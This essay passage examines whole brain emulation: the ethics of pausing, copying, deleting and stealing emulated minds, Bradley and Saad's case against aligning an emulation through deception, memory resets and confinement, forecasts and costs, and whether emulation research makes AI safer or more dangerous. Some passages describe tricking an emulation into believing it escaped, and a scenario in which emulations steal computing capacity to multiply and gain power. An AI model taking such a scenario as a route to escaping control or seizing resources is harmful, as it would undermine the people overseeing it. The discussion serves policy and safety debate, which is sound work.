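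The principle changes little for flies, because the rules on animal research mostly protect vertebrates and laboratories kill fruit flies freely. Eon Systems, which Sandberg advises, came closest to applying it in 2026. When Andregg announced the virtual fly, he wrote that nobody knows what it experiences and that the company was working to give it "a rich environment, not just a test box". He later told The Verge that the group thinks the fly is "conscious in a limited sense", according to *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026). The company's technical post doesn't mention welfare.

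The principle applies less strongly to a model that may not work like the animal. The Carboncopies Foundation argues that the neurons in a true emulation would have to fire in the same patterns as a living fly's, which Eon hasn't shown. This fly also can't form long-term memories, so it probably couldn't get bored with a test box.

An emulated mouse would be a much more serious case, and Eon hopes to build one within about two years. *The Mousing Problem* (2026), a preprint prompted by Eon's fly, argues that emulation makes digital suffering measurable. Researchers could measure activity in the emulated mouse's pain circuits, but that activity would be the same whether or not the mouse felt anything.

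### Could someone consent to a destructive scan?

Suppose Nora, the woman in the earlier examples, asks for a destructive scan while she is alive. Live Science describes this as equivalent to assisted suicide with an unknown chance of "success". If the emulation would be conscious and still Nora, the scan is more like very risky surgery. If it would be conscious but someone else, the technicians would be helping Nora die and creating a new person.

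That new person would have had no say. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, objects that emulations would depend on others for their survival and can't agree to this before they exist. If the emulation is Nora, however, she did agree before the scan. Her consent would still be less informed than a surgical patient's, because surgeons eventually learn how many of their patients survived, while nobody may ever learn whether Nora survived as the emulation.

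Current law would probably allow a person's brain to be scanned for emulation only after death. Companies already preserve the brains of people who have died, and researchers routinely slice and image donated brains. Pumping fixative into a living person would kill her, and in most countries her consent would be no defence. Assisted-dying laws don't clearly cover the procedure. Oregon's, for example, lets doctors prescribe a lethal drug to adults with less than six months to live, who must take it themselves.

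Waiting until a patient's heart stops is a problem for anyone who wants a good scan, because the best results so far came from brains that had fresh blood until the fixative arrived. *Vitrifying the Connectomic Self* (Hayworth, 2018) urges doctors and scientists to develop aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation now, long before anyone can scan a whole human brain. If it became an accepted medical procedure, lawmakers would have to decide whether dying patients could have it before their hearts stopped.

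### What about the failures?

The first human emulations will probably have something wrong with them. *Does whole brain emulation entail…* attributes mental disorder in an emulation either to the brain it copies or to flaws that engineers introduce while building it. Sandberg told Live Science that we would have a duty to look after brain-damaged emulations, and that researchers might not be allowed to switch them off.

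Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* quotes a stronger objection from the philosopher Thomas Metzinger. He argues that no ethics committee would let scientists engineer infants with mental disabilities for research, but the first conscious machines could be in much the same position, with nobody to represent them.

Tuning makes the problem worse because engineers would adjust a model's unknown numbers, run it, and discard the versions that behaved badly. Koene (2025), in *From Structure to Self*, lists this discarding among the field's ethical issues. If engineers tried 1,000 settings for Nora's brain and ran each for an hour, they might create 1,000 confused or terrified minds, with about six weeks of experience in total. They could reduce the risk by testing pieces of the brain separately and keeping the first complete runs very short.

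Engineers could also pause a suffering emulation until they knew how to repair it, which doctors can't do for a patient. Before the scan, Nora could leave instructions to stop any version that was in pain and couldn't express its wishes. Those instructions have authority only if the emulation is Nora. If it is someone else, she has no more right than a stranger to decide that it should die, and the engineers' duties are closer to those of parents. If it feels nothing, they can discard it like any other faulty program.

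### Pausing, slowing, resetting and deleting

An emulation can lose a lot by being paused, even though the pause doesn't hurt it. If someone paused Nora's emulation for ten years, she would wake up to find that her daughter had grown up. Running her slowly would have a similar effect. At a hundredth of human speed, eighteen years of her daughter's childhood would seem to last about nine weeks. Gizmodo reports that Sandberg has asked whether emulations should have a right to live in real time, so that they can take part in ordinary society.

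At $40,000 an hour, such a right would be impossible to guarantee to many people. Keeping someone paused is far cheaper, since the 3.5 petabytes needed for the state of Nora's synapses would fit on about 120 hard drives of 30 terabytes each. A society that couldn't afford to run every emulation could therefore still store them, although a promise to restart someone "when costs fall" would be easy to break.

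Sandberg told Live Science that death is bad for several connected reasons, including suffering and the permanent end of experience and identity. For an emulation, some of these harms can occur without the others. If Nora's emulation is restored from yesterday's backup after an accident, she might lose only a day of memories, unless the restored emulation is someone else, as some views of identity imply.

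Scott Aaronson's *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) suggests that the moral status of emulations could differ from ours for practical reasons, without anyone having to settle whether they are conscious. One practical difference is that people can restore a deleted emulation from a backup. This may be a good reason to treat deleting a backed-up emulation as less serious than killing, but it doesn't make cruelty less serious. If someone tortures a conscious emulation for an hour, restoring it from an earlier backup removes the memory but doesn't make the hour of pain any less bad.

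Deleting one of several copies raises the separate question of how much moral weight emulations of the same brain should have. *Replication Ethics* (2017) examines this question even assuming that all of them are conscious and keep the original's identity. Two copies that have lived apart for a year each have memories and plans that the other lacks, so deleting either loses something. If two copies have had exactly the same experiences, deleting one loses no memories, but if both are in pain, it is hard to believe that the second one's pain doesn't count.

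An emulation might also volunteer for a painful or lethal experiment, on the understanding that a backup would replace it. Live Science calls the morality of this an open question. The copy that suffers would at least remember agreeing, but people in medical experiments can normally withdraw at any time, and a copy that changed its mind halfway through should have the same right. If it withdraws, the researchers can't delete it as planned.

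### Stolen minds

Someone with access to the computer could copy an emulation without leaving any sign, as Sandberg warned in 2014. A conscious copy would be the victim of the theft as well as the stolen property, so police who found it running couldn't simply delete it. If the copy is Nora, the thief has kidnapped her, even if another Nora is safe at home. If it is a new person, the thief has violated Nora's privacy and imprisoned somebody else.

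Some dangers don't depend on consciousness or identity. An accurate copy that felt nothing would still contain Nora's passwords, her medical history and what her friends had told her in confidence. The living people most at risk would be those friends, along with Nora herself if she survived the scan.

A thief might not be able to search the file for memories, since neuroscientists disagree about whether anyone could read even one memory from a static map. In principle, it would be easier to run the file and interrogate the copy. An interrogator could question it for an hour, reset it, and try another approach, and the copy would never learn from earlier attempts. A frozen emulation would be enough for this. At $8,000 per experienced hour, 1,000 one-hour attempts would cost $8 million, which a government or a criminal after a billionaire's fortune might pay.

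For now, the size of the computer needed to run a stolen copy would give Nora some protection. But a thief could keep the file until computing got cheaper, and she couldn't change her memories the way people change a stolen password. Encrypting the file and splitting the key among several people would help. Keeping fewer backups would reduce the risk of theft but increase the risk of losing Nora altogether.

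### Who gets the house?

Suppose a destructive scan produces one emulation of Nora. The table shows what seems fair on each assumption.

| | Not conscious | Conscious, but someone new | Conscious, and Nora |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | Her heirs get them, and could own the emulation too | Her heirs get them, except what she left to the emulation | She keeps them |
| Debts | Her estate pays | Her estate pays | She still owes them |
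| Marriage | Her husband is a widower | Her husband is a widower | They are still married |
| Past crimes | Nobody is left to punish | Punishing the emulation would be unjust | She can stand trial |
| Vote | None | It needs citizenship of its own | She keeps it |

A legislature could let emulations own property and sign contracts before philosophers agree on whether they are conscious. Companies can already do both, though hardly anyone thinks companies are conscious. Until emulations have these powers, Nora would be wise to leave money to a trustee who would pay for the computer running her emulation.

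Copying would make an emulated person's rights and duties harder to settle. Sandberg asked in Live Science whether a contract would bind both copies of someone who had signed it, whether every copy would be guilty of what the original did, and whether an inactive backup would own a share of the property.

Dividing a person's assets and debts equally among the original and all copies would invite abuse. If Nora owed $500,000, she could make nine copies, leave each of the ten owing $50,000, and let the nine with no money go bankrupt. If a thief started nine copies of her, she would lose nine tenths of what she owned. A better rule would make Nora responsible for the copies she authorised and give unauthorised copies no claim on her money. But an unauthorised copy would then wake up with Nora's memories and nothing to live on, through no fault of its own, so the thief or the state should have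 to support it.

The earlier idea of a single shared vote would satisfy none of ten copies who disagreed.

### Bradley and Saad's case for delay

In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) argue that making an emulation safe would probably involve treating it terribly. They imagine a company in 2080 that builds an emulation called Emma. Her starting state averages the brain scans of thousands of volunteers, so she isn't a copy of anyone. At first she barely functions, and the company adjusts her by trial and error until she can think clearly.

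The company then tests whether Emma would harm humanity. It tricks her into thinking she has escaped, and when she makes a choice it dislikes, it erases her memory and changes her brain. It puts her through betrayal and bereavement to see whether her values hold. Later it runs many copies of her and sells their work, often resetting them to a moment when they believe they have just come back from a nice holiday.

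Bradley and Saad count ten wrongs: creating her for such a purpose, destroying versions of her, making her suffer, deceiving her, brainwashing her, watching her constantly, exploiting her, confining her, stunting her abilities and denying her any political say. Their argument goes like this:

1. Anyone who creates a powerful mind has strong reason to make sure that its values are safe.
2. The likely ways of doing so include deception, confinement and altering its beliefs, which would gravely wrong a human.
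3. An emulation like Emma has a substantial chance of having interests comparable to a human's.
4. There is therefore a strong presumption against creating and aligning such minds until developers can avoid or justify these wrongs.

They make the same argument about advanced AI systems that might have interests.

A company might reply that Emma's life is good overall. Bradley and Saad answer that helping a colleague get a pay rise doesn't entitle someone to punch her, and that pleasure given to later copies can't make up for harm to earlier ones. A company might also say that a less ethical rival would otherwise get there first. Bradley and Saad answer that if every company reasoned this way, their fear would create the race they were using as an excuse. Getting Emma's consent wouldn't work either, because the company would have to shape her mind before she could give it, and the tests require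 her not to know what is happening.

They think it unreasonable to put the chance that Emma has human-level interests below 1%, and argue that even a 1% chance would require a justification for testing her. In their story, her copies go through about ten billion years of testing, so 1% of that is 100 million years of possible mistreatment. Those numbers depend on speeds far beyond what looks possible on existing chips. But an airline wouldn't be allowed to run a 1% risk of killing each passenger, and testing one emulation for a month could raise the same objection on a smaller scale.

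The argument is weaker for an emulation of a particular person. Nora would already have her own values, so engineers would have less reason to shape them. She could also agree before the scan to a limited period of testing, including some deception, as people in drug trials agree that they may get a placebo. Her agreement would avoid the difficulty about Emma's consent, but only if the emulation is Nora. It also wouldn't justify selling her work or resetting her every morning.

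### Protection and the law

Chomanski thinks the main question is what other people will be able to do to emulations. He imagines a genie who offers to turn a frozen embryo into a child, but gives a man called Balthasar a device that can kill the child or alter its mind. Balthasar may accept if everyone always acts justly, but not if everyone is cruel. The real world is in between, so Chomanski concludes that the answer depends on institutions, and he prefers several competing ones to a single central authority.

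Competition would let Nora move to another company's computers if the first mistreated her. That would help, but moving her file would mean copying it, and she couldn't easily check that the old company had deleted its copy. Few companies could offer her 20,000 chips. She would also need outside inspectors and a court that could act before her owner could reset her.

No law or official proposal seems to exist specifically for emulated people. Idaho and Utah have laws that deny legal personhood to artificial intelligence, and a court might have to decide whether an emulation counts as artificial intelligence. According to *Digital Minds in 2025*, the code of practice for the European Union's AI Act lists risks to non-human welfare among the types of risk to consider, but this does not give emulations rights. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Neural organoids* (2026) makes recommendations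 about brain tissue grown in laboratories. Such tissue raises some of the same worries about creating something that can suffer.

PRISM's voluntary *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* also asks organisations to prioritise research that would help prevent the mistreatment of conscious AI systems. In 2010 the Gizmodo writer proposed a list of rights for conscious emulations, including rights not to be shut down or altered against their will, to keep their mental states private, and to decide whether to be copied. Unless these protections became law, an emulation would have to rely on the goodwill of whoever owned its computer.

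## Will AI overtake emulation, and should the research be sped up?

AI has already overtaken emulation. By late 2026 AI systems were solving famous problems in mathematics, while the best emulation work could reproduce a fly's feeding and grooming. The most detailed forecast puts the first human emulation in the late 2040s if everything goes well. Some people want to speed up the research, mainly because they would trust an emulated person more than an AI system. Their opponents say that the research would make AI more dangerous before it produced a human emulation, or that emulations would come too late and cost too much to help.

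### Forecasts for insects, mice and humans

Max Schons, who led the 2025 survey of the field, published forecasts in an October 2025 guide and a 2026 article. The table combines both sets.

| Brain | If all goes well | More cautious estimate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insect or young fish | 2029 | 2034 | About $100 million |
| Mouse | Mid-2030s | Mid-2040s to mid-2050s | About $1 billion |
| Human | Late 2040s | Late 2060s to late 2090s | Tens of billions of dollars |

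Schons says in the article the mouse and human costs could easily be ten times higher. The dates also depend on generous funding and on each stage succeeding before the next begins.

The insect budget is the most detailed. It includes $25 million for recording the brains of 50 animals, $50 million for mapping their wiring, $10 million for a virtual body and some experiments on neuromodulation, and $15 million for overruns. Schons writes "no guess" for the cost of further experiments on learning and the brain's chemical signals. His standard for a faithful emulation requires both, so the $100 million total is closer to a minimum than a central estimate.

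The human budget has a similar problem because it depends on mapping getting much cheaper. Extrapolating from mouse costs, Schons estimates that the first human connectome alone would cost about $100 billion, more than he expects the whole emulation to cost. He also expects the first emulations to combine data from many brains, so they wouldn't be copies of any particular person. He gives no date for emulating a particular person with their memories, which anyone hoping to survive as an emulation would need.

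Mapping costs have already fallen quickly. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that mapping a mouse brain would take up to 17 years and that proofreading alone would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Schons now thinks it could be done in about five years for $100 million, although elsewhere in the same article he says the low hundreds of millions.

Recording living brains has improved much more slowly. Schons thinks that, on current trends, recording every neuron in a mouse is decades away, and recording every neuron in a human could take centuries or prove impossible. He hopes software can learn to predict a neuron's activity from its structure. To train it, researchers would record small blocks of brain for about ten hours each and then map the same blocks. He can't say whether this would take about 10 blocks or 1,000, and he says the idea might fail entirely.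 The dates for mouse and human emulation depend on the software working.

Eon Systems, the company behind the virtual fly, is far more optimistic. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years, or by about early 2028. A US National Institutes of Health programme aims only to have the infrastructure for a complete mouse wiring diagram by 2033. Eon could build a mouse-sized model sooner by generating the connections from statistics, but that wouldn't be an emulation of a mouse. Untapped Ventures, one of Eon's investors, described an early funding round of $3.5 million, less than half a percent of what Schons thinks a mouse emulation would cost.

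Progress since Eon's announcement doesn't suggest the work is ahead of schedule. After the male fly map came out in September 2026, people posted videos of virtual flies playing video games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, looked for the code behind them and found that most of the demonstrations he could check didn't connect the senses to movement through the brain model. The developer of the Beat Saber demonstration said the fly had learned a single track and made little use of what it saw.

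### How small is the field?

According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), from the State of Brain Emulation Report, everyone who works specifically on emulation could fit in one workshop room. It puts worldwide funding for basic neuroscience at about $0.5 billion a year over the past 20 years, split among many small grants. Only a small part of that goes to emulation. Carboncopies calls itself the only organisation dedicated to the whole process, from collecting data to ethics.

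AI, by comparison, receives hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Even donors who want a digital brain may prefer to fund the training of an AI model, as with the Stanford project The Transmitter reported on.

The field is small, so one donor could make a big difference. The State of Brain Emulation Report lists useful projects ranging in cost from about $100,000 for a catalogue of all the public data on one species to $100 million for a first mouse connectome.

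### How much could AI speed up the work?

AI's recent progress makes forecasts for the 2040s hard to trust. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the length of the tasks AI can complete, most of them in software, was doubling about every 3.6 months. In the same month, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem posed in 1859. He found the proof with Anthropic's AI (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*).

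AI already does most of the neuron tracing, and better software could remove nearly all the human proofreading. AI could also choose which experiments to run and find faster ways to simulate the molecules in a synapse.

But AI can't make chemicals soak into tissue much faster. Expanding, staining and imaging a cubic millimetre of brain takes four to five days, mostly waiting, and a human brain has 1.2 million such blocks. Laboratories could process thousands at once, but would first have to build the microscopes and the robots to handle the tissue. Neurons grown in a dish take one to three months to mature before they can be used to study learning. Since scanning destroys the brain, a careful team would practise on at least one whole mouse brain before risking a person.

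*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, estimates that even if AI better than any human researcher arrived tomorrow, a human emulation would still take about six months with everything working the first time, and more realistically over a year. Schons is more doubtful. He expects AI to speed up some steps enormously, but thinks the gains won't multiply across dozens of steps that must happen in order and can each fail.

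If the memo is right, AI would do much of the research, so human emulation could arrive well before the late 2040s, though still after the AI that made it possible.

### The case for speeding up

In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, Anna Salamon argues that emulation might be a safer first step than AI. A very capable AI would change the world to suit its goals, and most possible goals leave no room for people. An emulation would start with a human's goals. People also know roughly what humans are like, so they could prepare laws and safeguards before the first emulation existed.

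Salamon doesn't expect a world of emulations to last. Emulated researchers could also build AI, and would do it faster, so the world would eventually have either advanced AI or a lasting agreement not to build it. The hope is that emulations would have more time to get it right. She imagines a country that is four years ahead of its rivals and runs its researchers at 1,000 times human speed, which would give them 4,000 years to work on safety. At the five times human speed that looks possible on existing chips, they would get 20 years, which would still be valuable but is only about the length of one career.

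Another of her arguments doesn't depend on such high speeds. As computers get faster, dangerous AI experiments get easier to run, and human researchers have less time to understand each new generation. Emulations would speed up along with the computers, so from their point of view the computers wouldn't be getting faster.

Davidad's proposal to emulate humans before 2040 was a plan along these lines. AI is now so far ahead that building emulations first would probably require the world to stop developing AI for years. Eon gives a reason for emulation that doesn't depend on achieving it before advanced AI. Its web page is titled *Brain emulation so humans can flourish in a world with superintelligence*, meaning a world with AI far more capable than people. But an ordinary person emulated at five times human speed would still be far behind such an AI, so emulation alone wouldn't let people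 keep up.

Steven Byrnes doubts that anyone can emulate a brain without understanding it, but in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023) he makes a narrower case for mapping the brain's wiring. He thinks future AI may learn the way the brain's cortex does. Its designers would then need to give it decent motives. In people, those motives start with drives built into older parts of the brain, such as the hypothalamus and brainstem. Wiring maps could help researchers work out how these drives lead people to care about one another.

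This would be useful even if nobody ever emulated a person, and maps of animal brains might be enough to start. It matters less if the most capable AI systems remain as unlike brains as today's language models.

### Would partial emulations make AI more dangerous?

Salamon said she was least sure whether anyone could make emulation come first. Progress needs better hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience, and all three could also speed up AI modelled on the brain.

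In 2026 a critic on an online forum turned this worry into a general argument against emulation research:

1. A brain has many parts and processes, and some are much harder to copy than others.
2. Researchers will therefore learn to copy some of what makes people intelligent long before they can copy a whole person.
3. AI developers can use any such "partial emulation" that makes their systems more capable, whether or not the result is anything like a person.
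4. Only a complete emulation would have human values, so a partial one brings the danger without the safety.
5. Emulation is so difficult that most projects will stop partway.

As the critic uses the term, a partial emulation could be a model that accurately predicts one neuron's behaviour over a long period, or just the method for making such a model.

Emulation researchers could try to avoid the problem by keeping their work secret, but the critic thinks a project that large would leak. They could also try to copy the brain without learning how it works, but anyone who can copy a whole brain could copy a piece of cortex first. Or they could leave out the rules by which neurons learn, which are probably what AI developers would most want. The critic guesses that the resulting frozen emulation would be about as useful as existing language models.

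The strongest reply is that AI has borrowed very little from the brain. The memo on the AI transition reviews the major advances in modern AI and finds a strong influence from neuroscience in only two, the neural network itself (1958) and a network design for images (1989). It finds none in the transformer, the 2017 design behind language models. The memo estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring human-level AI forward by less than a day for each year left until it arrives.

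The critic answers that AI developers have taken little from neuroscience because it has had little to offer so far, and that a project close to emulating a person would have much more. As evidence that developers would use whatever they could get, the critic cites Flourish, a company that reportedly has $500 million and wants to find the brain's "core algorithm".

So the history doesn't settle the matter, but the critic's argument works only if the brain contains something valuable that AI developers still lack and wouldn't soon find by themselves. It may, since people can learn many things from far fewer examples than AI systems need, but this becomes less likely with each year that AI improves without help from the brain. The argument is also much weaker against mapping the brain than against research on how neurons learn, and the critic accepts that Byrnes may be right about connectomics.

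### Would emulations come too late to help?

The memo opposes spending heavily on emulation for a different reason. Its author expects human-level AI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten, so emulations would arrive after the period when they were supposed to help. Work done by emulations would also be very expensive. An AI system can write a 2,000-word document for a few cents, while an emulation would take several hours at $40,000 an hour. The 20,000 chips needed for one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model.

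Supporters can answer that they want emulations for research, not ordinary work. Ten emulations of trusted researchers could do 50 years of thinking in one year for about $3.5 billion, and companies spend far more than that on AI.

One weakness of this reply is that the same researchers could be hired without being scanned. Fifty people working 2,000 hours a year at $200 an hour would cost $20 million a year, less than 1% as much as emulation, and nobody would have to die in a scanner. Emulation would have an advantage only on problems that one mind has to work through step by step, where it could fit ten years of thought into two, and even then the emulation's values might drift.

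Emulations would be most useful if governments agreed to pause AI development and the pause lasted until they were ready. The memo estimates how much extra money would help in that case. Suppose the pause has a constant chance h of collapsing each month, emulations take T months to build, and the money makes them ready Δ months sooner. The money matters only if the pause would have collapsed during those last Δ months, and the chance of that is about

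h × Δ × e^(−hT)

With T = 12 months, this is highest when h is 1/12. A very shaky pause would collapse before emulations were ready either way, and a very stable one would last long enough without the money. The memo guesses that $100 million would save 0.3 months, which gives a chance of 0.9% at most. It uses 0.3%, since the timing probably wouldn't be ideal. It then assumes a 1% chance of a world that pauses AI and has a real use for emulations, and supposes that having them in time would cut the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points:

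0.003 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.000003

Spending $100 million would reduce the risk by about three in a million. The memo concludes that this is probably not cost-effective, but that spending $10 million might be.

Supporters could reasonably object to that conclusion. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, lowering its probability by three in a million saves 24,000 lives on average, at about $4,000 each. That is cheap compared with most government spending on safety, so the memo's conclusion holds only if other ways of reducing the risk from AI are cheaper still. But nearly every number in the calculation is a guess. Putting the chance of a useful pause at 10% would make the result ten times as large, and anyone who accepts the argument about partial emulations might think the money does harm.

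### Computer security and open research

Peter Eckersley and Anders Sandberg concluded in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2013) that emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. If it came after computers had become very fast and cheap, huge numbers of fast emulations could appear almost at once. They also suggested, with less confidence, that it might be safer to scan brains before fully understanding them.

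They also thought the danger would depend heavily on computer security. If owners can protect their computers, someone who wants a million emulations has to pay for the hardware. But if computers are easy to break into, a group with one emulation could steal enough computing capacity to run a million copies, and quickly turn a small lead into a large amount of power. For now, such a theft would be hard to hide because each copy would need so many chips.

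Security also affects whether researchers should publish their work. Eckersley and Sandberg argued that openness would make emulation safer if computers can be kept secure, but might make it more dangerous if they can't. They tentatively favoured open science and open-source software.

The critic of partial emulations would worry that AI developers could use anything emulation researchers published. This concern is about the decades before anyone has a finished emulation, whereas Eckersley and Sandberg were mainly concerned with what people would do with finished ones. As a compromise, researchers could publish wiring maps but be more careful with discoveries about how neurons learn. That would be hard to keep up, because ordinary neuroscientists study learning for medical reasons and publish what they find.

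### What the disagreement depends on

Both sides mostly want people to keep control of advanced AI. They disagree about a few facts, some of which will become clearer in the next few years.

The most important question is whether AI development will pause. Without a pause, emulations will almost certainly arrive after AI that is better than people at most work, and Salamon's plan can't be carried out in its original form. The pause would also have to last long enough to develop emulation, which might take a year or two with help from very capable AI, but could take decades if governments stopped AI before it reached that level.

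Another question is whether AI developers can still learn anything important from the brain. One sign that they can would be a leading AI system that improved noticeably because of a discovery about the brain of a fly, fish or mouse. If good models of small brains appear and AI companies ignore them, the case against emulation research will look much weaker.

The answer also depends on whether researchers can copy a brain without understanding how it learns. If they can, emulation might need fewer of the discoveries that the critic fears. If Byrnes is right that they can't, emulation will take longer and produce more discoveries that AI developers can use.

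The insect project that Schons proposes would be a good test of this. For roughly $100 million, it could show whether scans and recordings are enough to build a model fly that learns as real flies do. But if the critic is right, a model that passed would also be one of the first partial emulations worth taking.
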